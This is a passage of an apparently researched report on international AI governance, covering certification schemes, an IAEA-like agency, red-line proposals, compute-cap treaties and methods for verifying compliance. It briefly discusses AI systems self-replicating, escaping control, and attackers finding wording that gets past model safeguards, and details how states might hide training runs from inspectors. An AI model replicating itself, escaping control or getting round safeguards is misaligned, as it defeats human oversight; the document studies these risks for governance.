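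| What has happened | Member | Cost of cutting off uncertified states | Cost of refusing and losing its own certificate | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small state loses certification | Y | 2 | 30 | Cut it off |
| A leading AI power loses certification | Y | 40 | 30 | Refuse |
| A leading AI power loses certification | Z | 25 | 30 | Cut it off |
| Y has refused as well | Z | 33 | 22 | Refuse |

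Y would give up a small partner to keep its trade with the other members, but not a leading AI power that matters more to it than those members combined. Z would have enforced the rules had Y stayed, but $8 billion of its $30 billion in trade with certified states was with Y. Once Y leaves, enforcement costs Z another $8 billion and membership is worth $8 billion less, so Z leaves too. Trager and colleagues write that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. Certification would therefore constrain small and medium-sized states much better than it would constrain the United States or China.

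Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A company can download a model from an uncertified state without anything passing through customs, and a buyer may not be able to tell which model was used in designing a product. The proposal acknowledges that trade controls would have to develop further to deal with these problems.

Its claims about trade law are more confident. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that are necessary for safety or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The rules on technical barriers also favour measures that follow international standards. A country that barred foreign AI under an agreed standard would therefore have a better legal defence than one that invented its own test.

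The record of existing bodies moderately supports the idea. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But better aircraft would have prevented many accidents without any audits, and a country can comply with rules on money laundering while the laundering continues. The stronger evidence is that so many states let outsiders audit their regulators.

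### Four separate institutions

Ho and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the certification proposal, are much less committed to a single design. They divide the work among four possible institutions and find serious problems with each.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing bodies it resembles | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | IPCC | Little settled science for experts to summarise |
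| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | States may not join, and standards may lag behind the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build AI systems and give poorer countries access | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Useful systems may also be dangerous |
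| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN | May draw researchers away from the companies that need them |

Ho and colleagues view the commission most favorably, as worthwhile in most circumstances. But climate scientists had an established field of research to protect them from political pressure, and experts on advanced AI have far less to draw on. The paper therefore suggests that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the technology better.

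The proposal leaves open how intrusive the governance organisation should be. The least intrusive option would be for states or companies to report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option would be to audit states, as in aviation, and the most intrusive would be to find and inspect large data centres. The more intrusive the option, the harder it is to reach agreement, so a body might have to start with self-reporting even if its founders wanted inspectors.

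Some of the institutions could support one another. A poorer country with no frontier developer gains little from submitting to AI rules, but it might accept them if joining the collaborative gave it access to good models. But a general-purpose model that can repair one country's software could also help attack another's. The collaborative would therefore have to exclude some states or withhold its best systems, and either would weaken the incentive to accept the rules.

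### Belfield's combination of four layers

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues for several layers of arrangements, each strengthening the one beneath it. The first is domestic regulation, under which developers would notify their government before a frontier training run. Over time, the government might require a risk assessment, then its prior approval, and finally independent tests before release.

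An International AI Agency would sit above this to harmonise the domestic rules and check compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits. Belfield wants it to grow out of work that governments had already begun on testing models. At first it would only compare what companies published with what they had promised, and it would try out inspections of data centres only in its last phase. The agency would monitor companies and facilities directly, which is the main difference from certifying states, though Belfield regards the two approaches as points on a spectrum.

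The third layer, a Secure Chips Agreement, would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Only a few countries would need to take part, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that lost access could keep using its stock but would soon fall behind. The threat of a cutoff would therefore stay effective for longer than it would with a good that can be stockpiled.

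A partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies would be at the top, training frontier models together. Belfield thinks a joint project with China would be neither feasible nor desirable, and expects the agency would probably consist of American allies too.

The combination gives countries a reason to join, which OpenAI's 2023 proposal did not. It is also more realistic about timing, since Belfield accepts that the process may take decades. Its weakness is that China would have to accept standards written by rivals who would be pooling their resources to stay ahead of it. Belfield argues that the chips agreement would treat China better than American export controls do, because it would offer a way to regain access to chips. But if China refused, the others would still have a reason to race.

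### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the debate about an inspection agency concerns how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. Inspectors need something to count. The IAEA mainly counts uranium and plutonium, and an AI agency would count advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

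Counting chips would help an agency monitor training but would do little to help it track finished models. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Training also takes less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 will take only 10²³ in 2032. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. An agency that counted chips could therefore know who was building the most capable models, but within a few years it would lose track of who could build models as dangerous as today's.

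Critics also object that AI is software and that inspectors can only visit physical things. Belfield answers that training is very physical. A frontier run in 2030 might use 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, and nobody could hide a site that large from satellites. The projection has held up fairly well. At their present rate of growth, the largest runs will reach roughly 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, a little under half of Belfield's figure.

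It is harder to see what happens inside a data centre. An enrichment plant enriches uranium, but a data centre may be training a dangerous model or serving millions of ordinary customers, and the two look the same from outside. A developer could also split a training run among several smaller sites. Inspectors would need technical ways to tell these activities apart without reading everyone's data. But nuclear inspection is imperfect too. Iraq concealed nuclear sites from the IAEA until after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency responded by relying more on national intelligence.

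Countries accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they wanted power stations, and Belfield's agency would offer a similar exchange for AI's civilian benefits. But AI lacks the physical dividing line between civilian and weapons use that nuclear technology has. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while weapons generally need about 90, and inspectors can measure the difference. No such measurement separates an AI model that finds security flaws so that a hospital can repair them from one that finds them for an attacker. Most countries can also already use AI without an agency's permission, so an AI agency would have less to offer them than the IAEA had in 1957, unless its members controlled the supply of chips or of the best models.

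Private ownership also makes inspection harder. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and reactors, whereas American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the American government about $3 billion, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. Companies have trade secrets to protect and can lobby against inspection, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when governments were negotiating a system of checks for the treaty against biological weapons. Those negotiations failed. But international inspectors do enter privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. AI companies might accept it more readily if inspectors checked only randomly chosen chips, as Belfield suggests, or if national regulators did the inspecting.

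Governments also have to agree that there is a danger worth inspecting for. Belfield saw a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states in 2024 that frontier AI could threaten national security, but admitted that scientists had reached no consensus on the risks of future systems. Tests of new models could change minds by showing what the models can help a criminal or terrorist do. Tests would probably be less persuasive about loss of control, because the worst outcomes involve systems that nobody has built yet.

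Some critics reject the IAEA as a model. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that its approach had already failed. North Korea is the obvious example, since it left the NPT and then tested a bomb. Belfield replies that most assessments judge the agency remarkably successful at spreading safeguards and detecting breaches. Both can be right, because the IAEA can detect a breach without being able to stop it. It reported North Korea to the Security Council long before the first test, but the Council did not prevent the test. An AI agency with the same powers might give governments timely warning of a reckless project, but they might still be unable to agree on what to do.

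The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on who gets inspected. The countries that already had nuclear weapons shared an interest in keeping them from everyone else, and they designed a system that required inspections only of the others. Trager and colleagues see less common ground among the great powers on AI, although these powers would all like to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small states. A system built on that shared interest could resemble the NPT, with the United States and China supervising the rest of the world. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023, by contrast, would have had to start with frontier companies, nearly all of which are American or Chinese.

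## Proposals for red lines and a treaty limiting the most capable systems

Most designs for an inspection agency did not specify what its inspectors would forbid. Other campaigners and researchers started with what to prohibit. Some want red lines, which would rule out particular uses or behaviours of AI, and others want a treaty to stop anyone from training models above a certain size.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

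On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The short statement warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and lists dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. Its one demand is that governments agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

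More than 200 people signed the open letter calling for red lines at its launch, and the number later passed 300. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Hinton, Bengio and Yao had already called for red lines at a meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The presidents and prime ministers who signed the letter had left office and could not commit a government to anything, so Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) overstated the signatories' power.

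The organisers' plan was much more modest than their deadline suggested. They hoped states would endorse a few red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue would set out a fuller list in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would open them. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, talks would only have started, and enforcement would still have been years away.

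By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines or a treaty limiting the most capable systems. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November, Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day he again urged them to begin negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the proposed red lines, this one has the longest diplomatic history, but formal treaty talks on it had not yet started.

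### A call without any lines

The text that people signed contains no red lines. The campaign's website gives examples, but the organisers endorse none of them. Even some people who worry about AI risk found the text almost meaningless. One critic compared it to asking governments to agree to govern AI well by the end of 2026. The critic also invented three bad red lines, against AI that threatens jobs, spreads inaccuracies or uses scarce water, and pointed out that they fitted the organisers' definition as well as the website's examples did. Signatories might have supported very different rules and would disagree once somebody wrote them down.

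One of the organisers replied that naming a specific red line would probably have ended the project, because even the core team was unsure about the wording and some versions could have done harm. On this view, diplomats and scientists should negotiate the exact text. The limits may also have to be somewhat arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, and having a figure matters more than whether it is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

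The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is some progress, but the agreement is on subjects and not yet on rules. Getting so many signatures probably required the vagueness, which also makes the signatures weaker evidence. They show that many prominent people want some prohibitions, but any particular prohibition might have far fewer supporters.

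### Could anyone tell when a line was crossed?

One proposed red line would forbid governments from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of these weapons. A ban on automatic launch is easy to define, but human control is harder to define when an AI system identifies an incoming attack, recommends a response and gives an officer two minutes to confirm it. Breaches would be nearly impossible to detect, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners inspect its command systems. States may comply anyway, because few leaders want a machine to make the launch decision for them.

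Another proposed red line would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI website, argues that this is easier to define than a ban on "power-seeking". An AI system may request more computing power just to finish a user's task, whereas an unapproved copy on a server is an identifiable event.

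But the organisers' wording covers systems *capable* of replicating, which is much broader than systems that have done so. Testers could look for the ability by giving a model the means to copy itself inside a closed network. The ability to write software and rent servers might be enough to pass such a test, so the ban could cover many useful models. It might also miss what worries people most, because a company could authorise a year of automated AI research with a single approval, and anything the system did to improve itself that year would then be authorised.

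**Weapons of mass destruction.** A third proposed red line would forbid the release of AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. Chemistry textbooks also facilitate it to some degree, so the rule would need a threshold for how much a system may help. Suppose testers give a harmless stand-in task to two groups of 200 novices, one using a search engine and the other using the model. Ten people succeed in the first group and 30 in the second, so the success rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Whether that increase breaches the rule would depend entirely on the threshold negotiators chose.

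Safeguards complicate the test. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests chosen at random, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would answer fewer than about one in 1,000. But attackers don't choose requests at random; as the post on the OECD's site points out, they search deliberately for wording that gets past a model's safeguards. The post therefore proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, as operators of nuclear plants must. It acknowledges that the makers of many current language models "probably" could not. Applied strictly, that standard would keep most frontier models off the market, so red lines of this kind would in effect be a halt.

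### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) openly proposed a worldwide halt to training models above a set amount of compute, except at a single secure facility where leading experts from the member countries would develop advanced AI. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs by anyone else, and would later monitor the hardware as well.

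*Taking control* (2023) suggested an initial limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone outside the consortium. Developers would need a review before training smaller models that still exceeded a lower "danger threshold", and the great majority of AI work would fall below both limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a similar moratorium into treaty language, borrowing from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

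Some plans would restrict the joint laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would allow only the laboratory to train models with more than 10²³ FLOP and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. The largest training runs of 2026 use about twelve times that upper limit.

A joint laboratory would end the race by becoming the only project developing the most capable models. Unlike a complete ban, it would also allow safety research on those models to continue. But the United States and China would have to give up their own frontier projects and trust each other with shared access to extremely valuable technology. If the partnership broke down, each country might use what it had learned to resume the race from a more advanced position.

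### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition open to all states. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. The last column of the table shows how long each amount of training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

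| Training | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Over two years |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | Over ten weeks |

The proposed treaty would let anyone own up to sixteen chips without supervision. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find every larger cluster and either move it to a declared site or put inspectors where it already was. Owners could keep using the chips to run existing models.

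A compute limit alone would become less effective as training became more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, in a little over five years a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit would match the largest models of 2026. The draft would therefore also forbid research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. It would also make teaching or publishing the prohibited work illegal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think these could be kept narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

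Members would not sell AI chips to states outside the coalition. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then turn to "other means" of disrupting the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an air strike.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of several years of solving misalignment problems, a scientific consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. This route might therefore also end in something like the joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

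### The argument over a halt

The first argument for stopping development is the size of the danger. AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at every mental task, and nobody can reliably give such a system a particular goal. If one escaped control, people might not get a second chance to control it. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI came to outperform people at everything.

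The other 62 per cent of respondents gave a lower figure. President Trump has gone further than most doubters, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Supporters of a halt answer that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The doubters' best response is that nuclear engineers can test components and study past accidents, while estimates of extinction rest on arguments about systems that do not exist. But that uncertainty does not make the risk small, so it is a poor reason for confidence in going ahead.

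Supporters must also show that the benefits of waiting would outweigh the harms. If more capable AI would save two million lives a year, a 20-year halt would mean 40 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would save that many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the total, the halt would need to lower the risk by five percentage points. These figures are only illustrative and leave out future generations and economic gains.

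People could keep using existing models and specialised medical AI during a halt, which would reduce the loss. Opponents can reply that a halt might barely lower the risk, because researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them. Scher and colleagues respond that companies have not solved much easier problems with their current models, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards.

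A government that cheated with 1,000 hidden H100 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days, but would need almost ten years to match the largest training runs of 2026. With 10,000 chips it would need about one year, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. A dangerous breach would therefore be much harder than a small one, as long as the research ban also held. If a secret group found a far more efficient method, the same hidden chips would become much more dangerous.

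Leaders are also less tempted to cheat as they come to see more danger in racing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026. This suggests that at least some of the laboratories would like a way out of the race, though slowing down is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

Enforcement could itself lead to war. The danger is modest if the United States and China together pressure a weaker state, but very serious if one suspects the other. Their joint council would approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to tolerate the suspected project or act alone against a nuclear power. Supporters reply that an uncontrolled race could also provoke an attack, if one country feared that its rival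 was about to gain a decisive military advantage. That is plausible, but a treaty that declares a rival's data centre a threat to all human life might make an attack easier to justify.

Finally, a halt would give governments great power over computing and research, and give two of them a veto over everyone else. Scher and colleagues answer that if development continues, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who think it is distant or impossible would be accepting surveillance to prevent a tyranny they do not expect. The objection applies more strongly to the joint laboratory than to a complete ban, because whoever controlled the laboratory would have the world's most capable AI and no competitor.

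## How an international body could check compliance

An inspection agency and a compute limit both depend on verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others keep it. Suppose a state has agreed to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third the size of the largest runs of 2026. It has reported none this year, and inspectors want to know whether it has hidden one.

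### What a hidden run would need

An AI chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, might average 40 per cent of that during training because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, so the same run takes about 1.3 million chip-days. The table is based on one kilowatt per H100, roughly the figure in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), and 1.4 kilowatts per B200.

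| Chips | Time with H100s | Power | Time with B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | 3.5 years | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 MW | 130 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | 13 days | 140 MW |

To train a prohibited model quickly, a state would need a site of 100 megawatts or more, which is very hard to hide. If it could wait 290 days, it would need 10,000 H100s or only about 4,400 B200s, which draw about 6 megawatts. Better chips therefore make the same violation smaller and harder to detect. With 1,000 H100s, the run would take so long that the model would be obsolete years before it finished.

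A state could train on chips that inspectors don't know about, or on known chips while lying about their use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, since a state will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught. The table shows how the main methods apply to this case.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2026 | How a state might evade it |
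|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chips that never reached a declared site | Could start now; weak for older chips | Smuggling, old stock |
| Satellites and power data | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips | Could start now, with access | Disguising what the chips compute |
| Features built into chips | The code and data that each chip used | Partly built, not secure enough | Hacking, older chips |
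| Sensors and network taps | More computing than the state declared | Small pilots | Hiding within the margin of error |
| Re-running samples of a declared run | False training records | Small pilots | Faked records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the above | Could start now | Small, loyal teams |

### Looking for undeclared chips

Sales records are a good place to start because the chip supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. An agency could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

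Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could account for much of the rest, but would still leave about a million chips unexplained, about 100 times the 10,000 needed for the hidden run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and leave cameras to show whether any were removed. They could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If a state declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 elsewhere, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves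 and see it before anyone could bring the missing chips back.

Satellites can find some sites that a state has not declared. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to examine one by one. However, only one public analysis supports the claim that satellites can reliably detect data centres this small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

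The 10-megawatt limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. A state might build underground or under water, but few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and hiring one would mean more people who could reveal the site.

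### Checking what known chips are doing

The state might instead hide the run in a data centre that inspectors already visit. Counting chips would not reveal this, since none would be missing. Inspectors would have to use compute accounting, which means comparing the work that the site could have done with the work that it declares.

A declared site with 100,000 H100s, for example, would have 9 million chip-days available over 90 days, and the hidden run would use nearly a third of them. If inspectors can confirm that genuine declared work used 80 per cent of the total, too little remains for the run.

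The same calculation is much less reassuring for a whole country. A state with a million such chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and the hidden run takes only 0.8 per cent of them. An accounting error of 5 per cent would be enough to hide six such runs. Inspectors therefore need to account for chip use at each site over short periods, so that a concentrated run stands out. A state could spread the work across many sites to avoid detection, but this makes training slower and more difficult.

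An operator could hide a computing run by exaggerating how long its declared work took. It might say that a job occupied the chips for 30 days when it needed only 20, and use the other ten for the hidden run. Power meters could expose this if the chips used more electricity than the declared job required, or if the pattern of use did not fit that job. Inspectors would need good models of how much time and power each kind of job should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

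Network taps, which copy a sample of the data travelling between machines, would give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. The device can be added to an existing site. Tapping every connection between the chips would be much harder, because some of the networking hardware is packaged with the chips and would need redesigning.

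Suppose a state declares a training run but says that it used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model during training, so inspectors could pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them on their own computers, and check whether they arrive at the second one. If the records are false for a tenth of the intervals between snapshots, a check of 30 random intervals has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false one.

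Inspectors can check training without repeating a whole interval. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a program that runs inside a protected part of a processor and checks a few layers of a model over a few training steps. The program confirms that the saved numbers match codes recorded earlier, repeats the calculation, and rejects that part of the training if the result differs by more than a small tolerance. A developer may still be able to pass any of these checks by constructing records of training it did not do. Researchers have found tests for some of these fakes but have no complete defence.

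**Features built into chips.** A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, which would be the most direct evidence. It could also help prove its location by answering messages from several servers in known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The proposed US Chip Security Act relies on this kind of location check, and *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, a conference report, says the bill passed a House committee almost unanimously.

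But the inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to attack them. Security features on other processors have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the protected mode on AI chips does not yet work across the hundreds or thousands of linked chips in a frontier run. If a flaw proved permanent, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors are less precise, but governments could replace them far more cheaply.

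### What staff could reveal

A large secret training run needs people to build the site, maintain the machines and train the model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Inspectors could interview such people separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. They could also protect and reward whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who spent three months on a large training run would then notice if their employer had declared those months as customer service. Regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff would make it harder for a government to keep a potential whistleblower away.

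The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of 200 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. An authoritarian government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and AI systems that take over research work will reduce the number of people who need to know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from whistleblowers to sting operations, and includes the prediction that automation will make checking harder.

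National intelligence agencies could look for the same evidence without the inspected state's permission, and an AI agency would probably rely on them, as the IAEA does. Inside a data centre, international inspectors would have an advantage over a rival state's officials, because the inspected state would have less reason to fear that they had come to steal its models.

### How to confirm a claim without learning secrets

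A frontier model is worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies its weights (the numbers learned in training) has the model. Data centres may also hold customers' records or do military work. States will not accept inspections that expose all this. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a procedure that could check the state's declared run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP while keeping the model private:

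1. As training proceeds, equipment at the site calculates a short code from the data, program and model at each stage, and gives the codes to the inspectors. Nobody can work out the contents from a code, but any change to the contents would produce a different code.
2. The inspectors later choose some stages to examine.
3. The developer sends the real data for those stages to a neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and secure.
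4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then repeat the work and count the operations.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the records passed.

A pass or fail result is one bit of information, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, so even thousands of results would reveal almost nothing about it. The inspected state could monitor everything that left the neutral centre, while the inspectors made sure that nobody had tampered with the computers inside.

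Parts of this system exist. Codes of this kind are standard in computer security, and Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But nobody has built a neutral data centre that rival governments trust, or networking equipment that can produce the codes at the scale of a frontier run. The developer could also feed false data into the system from the start, so compute accounting would still be necessary. Military sites are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to secret locations.

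In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Off-chip devices might take only months of concentrated work to design and deploy. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of research, but argued that more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

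The effort so far involves a small group of engineers, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Amodo, one of the firms involved, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These are the right experiments, but a hidden run would involve thousands of chips and a government determined to deceive. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support such work because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

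A complete halt would be easier to check than a duty to report, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without knowing anything about its software. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, points out that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work. This is a strong practical reason to develop the tools early. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also concludes from nuclear arms control that technical preparation should start even when an agreement looks unlikely.

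### Cheaper training and scattered sites

The agreement's threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP while the compute needed for the same performance falls. The next table shows how the hidden project shrinks if that compute keeps falling tenfold every two years. The figures assume a 290-day run on H100s, so better chips would shrink the project further.

| Year | Compute for the same performance | Chips | Power | What a satellite might see |
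|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chillers |
| 2028 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary-looking air-cooled chillers |
| 2030 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no obvious cooling |

Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but by 2030 it would have to cover anyone with 100 of these chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres already use at least as much power as 100 chips would, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work but would cost more.

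Baker and colleagues conclude from this trend that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. But an agreement can limit the capability to a few known developers for a time, and governments can use that time to repair software or prepare medical defences. Whether verification is worthwhile then depends on how well governments use the delay.

Splitting the run among many sites also makes it harder to detect. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each would use half a megawatt per site, well below what satellites can reliably detect. A chip registry would work better, because the 10,000 chips would be unaccounted for no matter how many sites they were spread across.

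Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves in and out of each group of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to it. For a trillion-parameter model, a full set of updates at two bytes each is two terabytes, while a written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections into and out of each group, perhaps of 128 chips, to a speed that is fast enough for answers but far too slow for updates. This would need only small changes to existing technology, but the limit might have to tighten over time because researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication.

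### Compute after pretraining

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of data, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further in particular skills. They can also let the finished model do more calculation before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these later stages, although larger pretraining runs still help.

This creates a loophole in the reporting rule. The state could pretrain a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, wait a month, and spend another 5 × 10²⁵ on further training. Neither run crosses the threshold, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model, including any earlier model it was built on, and inspectors would need records going back years.

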